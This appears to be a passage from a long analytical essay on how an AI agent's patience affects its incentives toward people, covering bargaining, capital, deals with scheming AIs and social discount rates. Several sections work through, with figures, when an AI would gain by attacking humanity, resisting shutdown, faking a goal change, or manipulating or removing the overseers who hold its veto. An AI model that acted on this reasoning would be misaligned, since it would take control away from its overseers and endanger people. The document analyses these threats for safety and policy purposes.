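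Rewriting its goal can make sense even by the AI's original goal. If the AI faces a 60% chance of immediate shutdown and the new goal would halve its paperclip production, rewriting the goal preserves 50% of the paperclips it could have made, while refusing preserves 40% on average. Patience makes no difference here, because both figures are shares of the same future. Unlike a promise, the new goal still protects people after they lose their power. But the programmers have to be able to check the change, at least in part. The AI in the story changes its goal honestly because it would probably be caught faking the change, but a more capable AI might be able to fake it without being caught.

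### The dispute over benevolence

Some writers have argued that intelligent self-interest would be enough to make machines benevolent. Waser (2008) made an early version of this argument in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say he held that friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. His evidence came from evolution, human history and the economic advantages of cooperating.

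In a forum post, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, Waser describes an agent that resolves to be ethical and improve its community "in order to obtain assistance, prevent interference, and most effectively achieve my goals". The community should punish members who are not ethical, even if only by withholding help. This is close to the repeated game above. The argument works for an agent that looks far enough ahead to value future help and belongs to a community whose help it needs. One commenter thought short-sightedness was a human problem that AIs would not share, and warned that an AI that takes too long a view could destroy humanity.

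In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, Waser (2010) proposed giving machines a fixed top-level goal that would be best for everyone, including the machines, rather than relying entirely on self-interest.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might lead to benevolence. An agent might find benevolence useful, develop a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each would be insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless people deliberately designed for it.

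Their objection to the first route is the most relevant to patience. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Fox said that useful benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, which people may not be able to do with a superintelligence. LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, which Fox and others edited, goes further, saying that benevolence is useful to an AI only when humans have roughly equal power.

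The repeated game does not require rough equality. As the table shows, people who can take away a third of a percent of a patient agent's yearly payoff may be able to keep it cooperating, provided they can do this indefinitely and the agent has no easy way to stop them. A patient agent also has good reason to look for a way to stop them, because it would enjoy the benefit for so long. Fox and Shulman's main point therefore still holds, though people might keep their leverage for longer than the wiki entry suggests.

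In the second route, an agent that is kind for its own advantage would come to value kindness itself. The wiki entry attributes the idea of such a shift in people to Immanuel Kant. According to the entry, the shift is unlikely in a powerful AI, because an agent that replaces its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. Miller and colleagues' paperclip story describes an exception, in which an agent gains by changing its goal because others can see the change.

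Cannon agreed that nobody should count on benevolence emerging by itself, but he disputed several of Fox's arguments. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the limits of useful benevolence, and Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. This reply is weak because animal rights campaigners mostly act out of concern for animals. Their movement is some evidence for the third route, in which intelligent beings come to care about weaker ones, but it provides little evidence about self-interest.

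Cannon also asked whether a superintelligence could win wars, make money or cure cancer if it destroyed the setting that makes those pursuits possible. That depends on the goal, since making money requires somebody to trade with but computing π doesn't require people. Finally, he doubted that a superintelligence could survive for long if it was too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made humans more benevolent. But those pressures acted on humans who needed one another. A superintelligence might face them only from other machines, and then it would learn to get along with those machines rather than with people.

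Newer forum essays repeat the optimistic claim. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that complex adaptive systems tend towards cooperation, and predicts that AI descended from language models will carry human values. *The Superwisdom Thesis* argues that any mind able to improve itself would recognise and preserve objective value, including the value of humans. Neither claim depends on the agent being patient, since an agent that valued people would have reason to treat them well at any discount rate. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by contrast, the philosopher Dung expects that a superintelligence whose final goals are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement.

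### When is cooperation better than aggression?

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) looked at AIs that might be able to overpower humanity but can't be confident of it. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in these AIs than in very powerful ones. When an attack is less likely to succeed, the AI also has less reason to attempt it. Its choice depends on how the expected value of cooperation compares with the values of successful and failed aggression.

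If cooperation is worth C to the agent, successful aggression A and failure F, and aggression succeeds with probability q, the agent attacks only if

q > (C−F)/(A−F)

Shulman suggested that if reliably safe AIs are infeasible, people could still reduce the risk by building AIs that need few resources to satisfy their wants. Suppose an agent would get 1% of the world's resources by cooperating, all of them by attacking and winning, and nothing by attacking and losing. If it values each extra unit of resources equally, it will attack whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If 1% of the resources gives it 95% of everything it could want, it will attack only when that chance is above 95%.

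A long horizon complicates this, because C and A are totals over time. An agent whose wants are easy to satisfy each year also wants the supply to continue. Suppose people fully satisfy it, but each year there is a 1% chance that they end the arrangement for good. This is the earlier model of an attempt that can fail, in which an agent with a discount rate of 0.1% needs only a 9% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the agent is patient, having modest wants does little to restrain it, because its motive is to secure its future supply.

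To address this problem, Shulman also suggested that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by successful aggression. For an agent with a discount rate of 0.1%, cutting the yearly chance that the arrangement breaks down from 1% to 0.01% raises the chance of success needed to justify aggression from 9% to 91%. A more patient agent requires a more reliable commitment, and few human institutions have kept any commitment for a thousand years.

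A want that is limited in total is easier to satisfy than one that renews every year. If the agent wants only a billion digits of π and needs ten years to compute them, a 1% yearly risk of shutdown still leaves it about a 90% chance of finishing. Attacking people would make sense only if it offered better odds than that. The agent might still want extra computers to check its answer, so even this limit is not perfectly safe.

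### Other uses for people

*Labour and knowledge.* In the earlier example of a health programme for technicians, the agent would need them forever. If machines replace them after ten years, an agent with a discount rate of 1% gets back only about 9.5 units for the 10 it spends, so it cancels the programme. An agent that doesn't discount would break even.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give reasons to expect machines to replace human workers. Once a machine does a job about as well as a person, it may cost less than a salary, and it can often work faster, for longer and with fewer errors. They expect that automating nearly all jobs will eventually make economic sense. A lower discount rate can make automation worthwhile sooner. If a machine costs 50 units and saves 1 unit a year indefinitely, the savings are worth 10 units at a discount rate of 10%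 and 100 units at 1%, so only the more patient agent would buy it. People's knowledge is even less lasting protection than their labor, because the agent can record it once and keep it.

*Correction.* *The Veto Variable* points out that an agent certain of its goal still has a reason to keep human oversight if it thinks it might pursue that goal badly and expects people to catch its mistakes. Suppose that about once a century people prevent a mistake that would have halved all later value, and about once in 300 years they shut the agent down needlessly. Oversight then saves around 0.5% of the agent's remaining value each year and loses around 0.33%. Patience increases the value at stake on both sides, so the choice depends on the agent's skill instead. If the agent improves until people catch such a mistake only once in 200 years, oversight saves 0.25% a year and is no longer worth its risks.

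Killing everyone is irreversible, and an agent might later discover that it had destroyed something useful. Suppose using up people's land and bodies would bring the agent 1 unit a year forever, and there is a 1% chance that further study would show living people to be worth 11 units a year to its goal. If the agent waits for the answer, its expected yearly gain afterwards is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 units, compared with 1 unit if it doesn't wait. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

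Waiting is worthwhile if the 10% improvement makes up for the delay. The agent would wait at most 3 years for the answer at a discount rate of 3%, almost 10 years at 1%, and about 95 years at 0.1%. So patience benefits people here, and an agent that did not discount at all would wait for any finite time.

But information gives the agent a reason to protect people only while there is something left to find out. In this example, the study finds nothing in 99 cases out of 100, and the agent then uses up the land and the bodies as it would have done at the start. It could also shorten the wait by studying people more intensively, which might be unpleasant for them. Or it could preserve genetic data, archives and a small population, and use everything else immediately.

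An agent that no longer fears people may still fear other powerful agents. Miller and colleagues distinguish an AI that is by far the most powerful agent, and need not worry about how others treat it, from one that faces a few others strong enough to punish it. These others might punish it for harming people because they value people, or because they see the harm as a warning of how it would treat them if they became weak. In the repeated game, such punishment would keep the AI's payoff after a betrayal below 3 even if people had lost all their power.

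If those other agents are far away, only an extremely patient agent will care about meeting them. In the paperclip story, the AI meets alien superintelligences after it has consumed the resources of nearby galaxies. If that meeting is a million years away, an agent with an annual discount rate of 1% gives it a weight of about 10⁻⁴³²¹, while an agent with an annual rate of one in a million gives it a weight of about 37%.

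Fear of other agents protects people only if those agents find out about the harm and object to it, and they might prefer to share in the proceeds. Strong agents could also keep agreements with one another that exclude people, since breaking a promise to someone powerless is weak evidence of how an agent treats its equals. Fear of other agents seems to be the most durable of the instrumental reasons because it doesn't depend on human abilities, but people can do the least to secure it.

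### Human welfare and human authority

*The Veto Variable* is mainly about "settled" agents, which expect people's interventions neither to teach them anything useful nor to catch their errors. If people override such an agent with probability v, and an override reduces its achievement by L on average, its expected loss is vL. This holds for nearly every goal that does not itself require people to exist and do well, so a settled agent gains if people become less likely to use their veto.

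The paper says an agent could respond in four ways. It could comply, make itself indispensable, influence people, or remove them. The first two can be good for people, at least for a time. Contented people who rely on an agent have little wish to switch it off, so the veto can give even the π agent a reason to keep them healthy and well supplied.

The argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The agent's response, if any, depends on what it must give up for each option and how likely that option is to work. For example, if people override the agent with probability 10% and it loses 100 units when they do, its average loss from the veto is 10 units. A campaign of influence that takes 2 units and has a 50% chance of removing this threat is worthwhile, because it recovers 5 units on average. If the probability of an override is only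 3%, the average loss is 3 units and the campaign would recover only 1.5, so compliance is better. An agent that gives people no reason to override it may therefore have no reason to manipulate them. Patience usually raises L, just as it raised the loss from shutdown in the earlier models. The paper cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which more patient agents give up more to control whether somebody presses their shutdown button.

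An agent whose goal really is human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but that goal doesn't necessarily stop it from taking away people's power to overrule it. If the agent expects some overrides to be mistaken, for instance because a company or a regulator is worried about liability, it can increase total welfare by preventing them, and people might then live comfortably but never use the off switch.

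This is easier because few people hold the veto. If 1,000 overseers control an agent that serves 8 billion people, and the agent ruins the lives of all 1,000, it loses about one eight-millionth of total welfare, provided everyone started at the same level. It gains overall if removing them from the decision raises total welfare by more than that. These figures are only illustrative. *The Veto Variable* deliberately gives none, on the grounds that the ranges it would have to assume are the weakest part of the argument.

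The paper also describes welfare goals for which the argument fails. If living under unaccountable power is itself bad for people, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of a good life implies, then capturing the overseers harms all 8 billion of them. The argument also fails if respect for people's autonomy is a rule that the agent may not break for any gain, or if the agent expects to need correction.

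That last exception may cover more agents than the paper's framing suggests. A capable agent should know that it can make mistakes, especially in a plan that runs for centuries, and it would have to be unusually confident to give human correction no value. But even an agent that isn't fully settled, and so values correction, can want the veto gone if mistaken overrides set it back more than useful corrections help it, as in the oversight example above.

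### Staying alive and living well

People who can still punish an agent can refuse to cooperate unless everyone has a good life, and they decide what counts as good. When the agent has other reasons to look after people, it sets that standard itself. If it wants information, a few thousand captives may be enough. If it wants to avoid being overridden, it needs people to be content or misinformed, whichever takes fewer resources. If it wants its mistakes corrected, it has to do more, because overseers are useful only if they are well informed and free to disagree, but it has this reason to look after only the overseers.

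A patient agent that relies on human labour can have reason to treat workers well, not just keep them alive. A technician might produce 1 unit a year for 40 years if the agent treats her well, or 1.5 units a year for 10 years if it works her to exhaustion. At a discount rate of 20%, working her to exhaustion is worth more, at 6.3 units against 5.0. At 10%, treating her well is worth slightly more, at 9.8 against 9.2, and at 1% it is worth far more, at 33 against 14.

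This comparison assumes that nobody replaces the technician. If the agent can replace her, exhausting one worker after another yields 1.5 units a year indefinitely, minus the cost of a new worker every ten years. Good treatment yields 1 unit a year, minus the same cost every 40 years. An agent that does not discount and judges by the long-run average would then work people to exhaustion whenever a replacement costs less than about 6.7 units.

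## What happens when a patient agent bargains and trades with less patient people?

Even an agent that keeps every agreement can end up with most of what it and people produce together, because it is more patient. To isolate the effect of patience, assume that both sides respect property and keep their word, so cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of punishment as it did in the repeated game. People discount the future at 3% a year and the agent at 0.1%.

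### Dividing the gains

Suppose people and the agent can earn 100 units more by working together than apart, but must first agree how to divide the gain. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses this kind of bargaining. One side proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counter-offer one period later. There is no deadline, so the offers can continue indefinitely.

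Let x be the share the agent keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share people keep when they make it. Let γₐ and γₚ be the discount factors of the agent and of people for one period. If people reject the agent's offer, they can get y one period later, which is worth γₚy to them now. The agent therefore offers them exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − γₚy. By the same reasoning, people offer the agent γₐx and keep y = 1 − γₐx. Putting the second equation into the first gives

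x = (1 − γₚ)/(1 − γₐγₚ)

With a year between offers, the agent asks for 96.8 units and leaves people 3.2. People accept at once because refusing would get them 3.3 units a year later, which are worth 3.2 today at a 3% discount rate. The division depends on how much each side would lose by waiting, even though neither side waits.

When offers follow each other quickly, it no longer matters who goes first, and the agent's share becomes people's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, ρₚ/(ρₐ+ρₚ). With the agent at 0.1% and people at 3%, the agent gets about 97%. If the agent discounted at 1%, it would get 75%, and at 3% it would get half. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so an agent at 1% facing people at 30% would also get 97%.

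*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why people can't improve their share by announcing that they will hold out for half. The agent can ignore a threat that people would not want to carry out when the time came. Once we rule out such threats, only one division is left. Let m be the least the agent could get when it makes the first offer, and M the most people could get when they do. People would accept anything above γₚM, so m is at least 1 − γₚM. The agent can always refuse and get at least γₐm later, so M is at most 1 − γₐm. Together, these bounds imply that m is at least x. The same argument with "least" and "most" swapped shows that the agent can't get more than x.

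### How much should we trust the 97%?

The 97% is a share of the *gains* from the deal, so people still end up 3 units better off than without it. They can get more if they have a good enough outside option. Binmore and colleagues show that an option worth less than what a player would get by continuing to bargain changes nothing, because leaving would be an empty threat. But if people could get 20 units from another partner, the agent would have to leave them 20, however patient it was.

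The risk of being shut down also weakens the agent's bargaining position. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone shuts it down before it reaches an agreement, it bargains as if its discount rate were 1.1%, and its share falls to 73%. This assumes that people could make the same deal with a replacement. People could also let a more patient institution negotiate for them. A fund that discounted at 0.1% would get half, but it would have to be willing to wait even while the people it represents were asking for the money.

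*Walrasian Bargaining* notes that the shares in Rubinstein's model depend on how often each side makes offers, as well as on patience. If people and the agent are equally patient, but people need nine days to prepare a counter-offer and the agent needs one, the agent gets 90%, because people face a longer delay whenever they refuse an offer. A machine that answers within seconds would get nearly everything. This advantage disappears under the procedure that the paper examines, in which one side names a price and the other chooses how much to trade at it. As both sides become very patient, the result approaches the ordinary competitive price, whichever is more patient.

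Rubinstein also considered bargaining in which each side loses a fixed amount for every period without agreement, which can leave people worse off than discounting does. Suppose people and the agent are dividing 100 units, and each month of delay loses people 2 units and the agent 1. The agent gets all 100 units when it makes the first offer and 99 when people do. A small difference in losses is enough to produce this result, so people who need the money for food or medicine would be in a weak position even against a fairly impatient agent.

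Binmore and colleagues point out that the prediction also fails if the two sides divide a dollar into whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99 per round. *Any* division can then be an equilibrium, because waiting one more round costs less than a cent, the smallest amount either side can concede. They think bargainers usually notice small amounts of money more readily than small delays, but that may not be true of machines that exchange offers every second.

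People sometimes reject offers that they should accept according to the model. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. The model fitted the data best when it included a tendency to refuse unfair offers. An agent that knew people would turn down 3% would offer more, so their sense of fairness would benefit them, even though a calculating bargainer would regard it as a mistake.

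### Who ends up owning the capital?

Patience also affects how much each side saves. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that if people differ in their patience, the most patient will end up owning all the capital while everyone else lives at subsistence level. Becker derived a version of this result in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980).

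Becker's households live forever, foresee the future correctly and each discount at a constant rate. They earn wages, trade in competitive markets and can't borrow against future wages. A household saves more while the return on capital is above its discount rate, and runs down its savings when the return is below it. The return falls as capital builds up, and can settle only at the discount rate of the most patient household, where every other household runs down its savings. If an agent discounts at 0.1% and people at 3%, the return falls to 0.1%, the agent ends up owning all the capital, and people live on their wages. They may live quite well if the abundant capital makes their labour productive, but not if machines do the work instead.

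The economy can settle in this state, but Becker and Ciprian Foias found in 1987 that it doesn't always get there. It does in a later version of the model that uses continuous time.

If the economy takes centuries to settle, the path matters more than the final state. In a simpler example, people and the agent both live off investments that return 5% a year. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, an investor spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. People spend 3%, so their wealth grows by 2% a year. The agent spends 0.1%, so its wealth grows by 4.9%. If the agent starts with 1% of all wealth, it needs ln(99)/0.029 years, or about 160, to reach half.

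| Year | People's wealth compared with today | Agent's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 7 times | 16% |
| 160 | 25 times | 51% |
| 200 | 55 times | 77% |
| 300 | 403 times | 98% |

The agent gets rich by saving. When it owns half of everything, people still spend 30 times as much as it does, and its spending catches up with theirs only after about 276 years. Until then, most of its wealth consists of factories, power stations and computers that could be producing things for people to buy.

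### When a smaller share makes people worse off

In the table, people become steadily richer even though their share of the growing total shrinks. Several things could instead make them poorer in absolute terms.

The return might fall, as it does in Becker's model. At a return of 2%, people who keep spending 3% of their wealth each year would lose 1% of it a year. Even if the return doesn't fall, people could need things whose supply doesn't grow. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, then by year 200 people could afford less than a quarter of the land they can afford today, despite being 55 times as rich. Landowners would be safe as long as they kept their land, but renters would not. The same applies to anything else that the agent also wants and nobody can make more of.

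Wealth can also buy political influence, which makes the assumption that everyone respects people's property harder to defend. A government could prevent this concentration of wealth with a tax. In the example, taxing the agent's wealth at 2.9% a year would slow its growth to 2% and hold the shares constant. But governments would have to maintain and enforce that tax for centuries against an agent with a growing interest in ending it.

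Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines when taxes, transfers and prices could produce a good outcome in an economy with superintelligent agents. Under a standard theorem in welfare economics, markets can reach any efficient outcome if certain conditions hold and a government first redistributes wealth appropriately. Perrier argues that the theorem would need extra conditions in an economy with such agents. Money may be unable to replace some rights, such as control over one's own life, so the law would have to protect them directly. An agent might also change what people want, or plan and negotiate over periods too long for institutions to respond to, and transferring money does little about either problem.

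A trade that both sides welcome can still harm people who have no part in it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* starts from a case in which humans form one bloc, AI systems form another, and both value resources linearly and do not discount. They have nothing to trade, because whatever one bloc gains, the other loses. If one side is more patient than the other, both can gain by dividing resources over time. For example, people could keep all resources for the next 300 years and then hand everything to the agent. If resources yield the same value every year, people who discount at 3% keep 99.99% of the discounted total, and the agent gets 74% of what it would have had by owning everything from the start. Both sides do extremely well by their own valuations, but the people alive after year 300 get nothing.

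### Should a machine share people's discount rate?

In an online discussion of machine values, one participant wanted designers to give AI systems a high discount rate, because patient agents are hard to control through market incentives. He expected an impatient machine to spend its money on pleasures rather than invest it. A critic objected to relying on trade at all, because the machine would soon have all the money and people would have nothing to bargain with.

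The supporter of steep discounting then argued that a machine that cares about human welfare should discount it at the same rate as people do, because it could otherwise use the difference to threaten them. Suppose the machine discounts human welfare at 10% a year and threatens to cause a loss of 100 units in 50 years. People who discount at 3% value that loss at 23 units today, so they would give up a lot to prevent it, while the machine values it at less than 1 unit. A machine that is more patient than people could instead threaten delay. Postponing 10 units of welfare by 30 years is a loss of 5.9 units to people who discount at 3%, but only 0.3 units to a machine that discounts at 0.1%.

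The argument works only if the machine wants something besides human welfare, since otherwise it would have no use for what it extorted, and only if people believe the threat. Carrying out the threat would still leave the machine slightly worse off, so by Binmore and colleagues' standard people could dismiss it unless the machine gained something from following through, such as a reputation for carrying out its threats. A mismatch in discount rates makes the machine's loss small, so a small gain would be enough. Matching the rates removes this source of leverage, but the machine could still threaten things that people value more than it does for reasons other than discounting.

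The critic raised two further objections. A machine that wants for people what they want for themselves would already weigh their future as they do, without any discounting of its own. And the machine's power matters more than its discount rate, because a more powerful machine will probably get its way however it discounts. The best protection is therefore to make sure it wants what people want.

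This second objection is right if nothing makes the machine keep agreements. If it does keep them, relative patience can determine nearly the whole division in the bargaining model. Neither participant settled whose discount rate the machine should match. People differ in their patience, and a machine that copied the average person's 3% would agree to the 300-year handover above.

### Paying an AI now or later

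Some researchers have proposed making deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control, for themselves or through a successor that shares their goals. Such a system can expect to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals, so it might accept payment for revealing its aims, pointing out security holes or stopping its sabotage of safety research.

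The AI's payment would go to a foundation that spends it on the AI's behalf. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow, held until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal. This suits a patient AI but fails with one that strongly prefers to use its resources now. For example, $1 million invested at 5% grows to $4.3 million in 30 years. If the AI values money in proportion to the amount, the future sum is worth $4.2 million today at a discount rate of 0.1%, but about $250,000 at 10%.

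A patient AI also has to consider whether it will ever get the money. If there is a 5% chance each year that people break the promise or lose the ability to keep it, the $4.2 million is worth only $900,000 to the AI, and it would rather have the $1 million now. The yearly risk of default adds to the AI's discount rate, as the risk of shutdown does, so the AI prefers escrow to immediate payment only if the yearly return is higher than the total. If the AI could safely invest the money itself, it would have no reason to prefer escrow at any discount rate.

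*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* doubts that an AI could safely hold money, because AI systems have no legal standing to own property and people could take the money back. The essay therefore favours payments that the AI can check immediately and that people can't reverse. Payments that bring little long-term influence would appeal mostly to myopic systems, while patient and ambitious ones would want resources they could use far into the future.

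Impatient systems are the easiest to make credible offers to, but *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* observes that they also pose less risk of a takeover and have less to offer. A deal with one could still be valuable if it revealed that the system's training had gone wrong. The patient systems that people most need to bargain with want the promises that are hardest to believe. The paper gives the example of a sincere offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that people follow through, and the AI halves the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence it sees, the offer is worth only 12.5% of all future resources to it. That might deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but people would have to promise an enormous share of resources to achieve it.

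AI systems have good reason to be suspicious of what people tell them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* stresses how much control people have over what a system sees. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* says that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and proposes that companies publicly commit to rules about when they will be honest. If companies do this early, later systems could find a long record of the policy. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests making commitments through people whose contracts the courts already enforce. The AI would have to trust those people to act for it, but it wouldn't need a court to recognise its own rights.

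Paying an AI late has one advantage for people if the AI believes the promise. It then has a stake in people remaining in control, since only they would pay it, so it has a reason to keep its side of the deal even when nobody can check. This stake is worth much more to a patient AI than to an impatient one. But Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of which entity people would be negotiating with, and over what period. A payment in 30 years can motivate an AI only if what it wants outlasts the conversation in which it agreed to the deal.

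## If an agent cares about human welfare, whose welfare does its discount rate favour?

An agent whose goal is human welfare needs no other reason to keep people alive. But most of its possible actions would help some people more than others, and many of these people would live at different times. Its rate of pure time preference then determines how much welfare for people at one time it would give up for welfare at another.

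### The Ramsey rule

Governments make this kind of comparison when they decide how much to spend on preventing later harm, for example from climate change. A *social discount rate* tells them how quickly to reduce the weight of future benefits and costs. The usual formula, the *Ramsey rule*, goes back to the 1928 paper in which Frank Ramsey made his conjecture about patient people and capital:

r = ρ + ηg

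Here r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, and ρ is pure time preference. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

If consumption grows at rate g, people in year t are e^(gt) times as rich as people today, so an extra dollar does only e^(−ηgt) times as much good. The agent multiplies that good by e^(−ρt) because it comes later. The product is e^(−(ρ+ηg)t), so the discount rate is ρ + ηg.

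The best-known dispute over these numbers is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern led a 2006 review for the British government that called for large and early cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus argued for a more gradual start. The table uses typical values from that debate.

| | ρ | η | g | r | Worth paying now to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
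| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Most of this gap comes from how rich Nordhaus and Stern expected later people to be, and how much less they thought a dollar would matter to those people, rather than from impatience. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's ρ and kept his own η and g, he would have paid about $18,000.

Stern and Nordhaus also chose ρ on different grounds. Stern thought it wrong to give people less weight because they live later, and he set ρ at 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that his model would match investors' actual returns.

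An agent that scores welfare directly should apply only ρ, because ηg adjusts for an extra dollar being worth less to richer people. If it mistakenly applied Nordhaus's full 5.5% rate to lives, it would treat one death today as equal to 211 deaths a century from now. The figure is 4.4 deaths at his ρ of 1.5%, and 1.1 at Stern's ρ of 0.1%.

The distinction matters more if AI speeds up growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider growth of 30% a year once machines do all the work. With η = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, an agent that expected such growth would discount consumption at 48% a year, so a dollar in ten years would be worth less than a cent today. Anyone who watched only how the agent spent money would think it was very impatient. If it expected people to get poorer instead, g would be negative, and it might value a later dollar more than a present one.

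### Should later welfare count for less?

In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that pure time preference has no place in decisions that affect other people. They based part of their case on its long-term implications. At 5% a year, one death now outweighs a billion deaths 425 years from now. They also ask the reader to imagine dying young of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At just 1% a year, welfare in her day would have counted about 700 million times as much as welfare today.

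Cowen and Parfit compare time with space. Distance often goes along with things that matter, such as how well we know people or how sure we are of helping them, but nobody proposes to count people for 1% less per mile. They think we shouldn't discount people by the year either. If a later benefit is uncertain or will go to richer people, an agent can allow for that directly, and it will make mistakes if it uses the date as a stand-in.

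One reply is that later people may never exist. This is a good reason to give their welfare less weight, and Cowen and Parfit can accept it because it concerns probability. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% amounts to nearly 10% per century. But extinction risk, like the risk of shutdown, can't serve as a fixed discount rate for an agent that can reduce it.

Another reply appeals to special obligations. Parents may put their own children first, and an agent that people build today might owe them more than it owes strangers, just as a government owes more to its own citizens. However, such ties don't fade at a constant rate. Someone born in the year 3000 is no more a stranger to us than someone born in 2500, yet a discount rate of 1% a year gives the later person about 1/145 of the weight. Cowen and Parfit add that a duty to put your family first when handing out benefits doesn't permit you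 to seriously harm other people.

Special obligations also make an agent's plans unstable unless its designers define those obligations carefully. An agent that favours "people alive now" and keeps updating who that includes will abandon its earlier plans, as an agent with a rolling horizon does. Favouring a fixed list of people avoids this, but it leaves the agent with nobody to favour once they have all died.

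The hardest objection for Cowen and Parfit is that a zero discount rate demands too much of whoever is alive. Suppose an agent manages all of humanity's wealth, which returns 5% a year. At η = 1, as for the investors in the previous section, the best share of that wealth to spend each year equals ρ. If ρ is 3%, people alive at the time spend 60% of their income. If it is 0.1%, they spend 2%, and as ρ approaches zero they spend almost nothing, because each dollar saved always does more good later. In the 1990s the economist Kenneth Arrow used calculations like this to argue that morality can't require us to give all generations equal weight.

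A higher η makes the demand to save less extreme. The best share of wealth to spend each year is (ρ + (η−1) × 5%)/η, so at η = 2 people would consume half their income even if ρ were zero. Saving the other half is still a very high rate. The problem seems to be asking so much of one generation, and an agent could have a limit on how much it may ask. Pure time preference is a poor substitute for that limit, because the 1% rate that keeps people from having to live on almost nothing also lets the agent bury poisonous waste that will leak in a thousand years.

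### A policy that depends on the rate

Suppose a benevolent agent governs the world and is considering a policy that would reduce the welfare of each of 8 billion people by a tenth for 50 years, a total loss of 4 × 10¹⁰ life-years. In return, the policy adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10¹⁶ life-years a thousand years from now, which is as much life as 10 billion people would have in a million years. The expected gain is 10¹¹ life-years. The table shows the loss and the expected gain in billions of discounted life-years.

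| Pure time preference | Loss to people now | Expected gain later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 |
| 0.1% a year | 39 | 37 |
| 1% a year | 31 | 0.005 |

With no discounting, the agent adopts the policy. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the loss is more than 6,000 times the gain, so the agent rejects it. The gain and loss are equal at about 0.094% a year, so even Stern's 0.1%, which many economists consider very low, is just high enough for the agent to reject the policy.

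An agent that does not discount future welfare would therefore impose half a century of hardship on everyone alive for a benefit that will almost certainly never arrive. Its motive would be unselfish and its arithmetic correct, but its decision would depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If the true chance of the benefit is one in a million, the policy's expected loss is four times its expected gain.

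The example also makes the policy easier to accept by placing all 10¹⁶ life-years at one date. If they were spread over a million years, the agent would accept the policy only if it discounted at less than about 0.0002% a year.

An impatient agent can benefit people living soon at the expense of people living much later. Suppose it can raise the welfare of 8 billion people by 1% for 50 years by using a material that will kill 100 billion people in a thousand years' time, each of whom loses 100 years of life. The benefit is 4 billion life-years and the harm is 10,000 billion. Discounted at 1% a year, these shrink to about 3.1 billion and 0.5 billion, so the agent uses the material, which it would refuse to do without discounting.

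### What rights would change

Both agents add up welfare and do whatever gives the highest total. A designer could instead forbid the agent from seriously harming people without their consent, whatever the total. This rule would block both policies at every discount rate, because people's right not to be poisoned is equally strong whenever the poisoning happens. The agent could still propose the 50 years of hardship and let people vote on it, or look for volunteers.

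Rights are harder to apply to risks. Almost anything an agent does has some tiny chance of killing someone in a thousand years, so a ban on all risk of harm would stop it from doing almost anything. If the rule ignores risks of one in 100,000 or less, the agent can take 100,000 independent risks of that size, which together have about a 63% chance of harming someone. The rule therefore has to limit the agent's total risk as well as the risk of each action.

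Parfit found another difficulty, the *non-identity problem*. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. People born into a poisoned world might owe their existence to the policy that poisoned it, so it is hard to say the policy made them worse off. One answer is to give every person, whoever they turn out to be, a claim to a minimum standard of living.

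A rule against doing harm usually still permits failing to help. For an agent that runs most of the economy, there is little difference between the two. If it decides not to build a sea wall and people drown 80 years later, it seems fair to say either that the agent harmed them or that it failed to help them.

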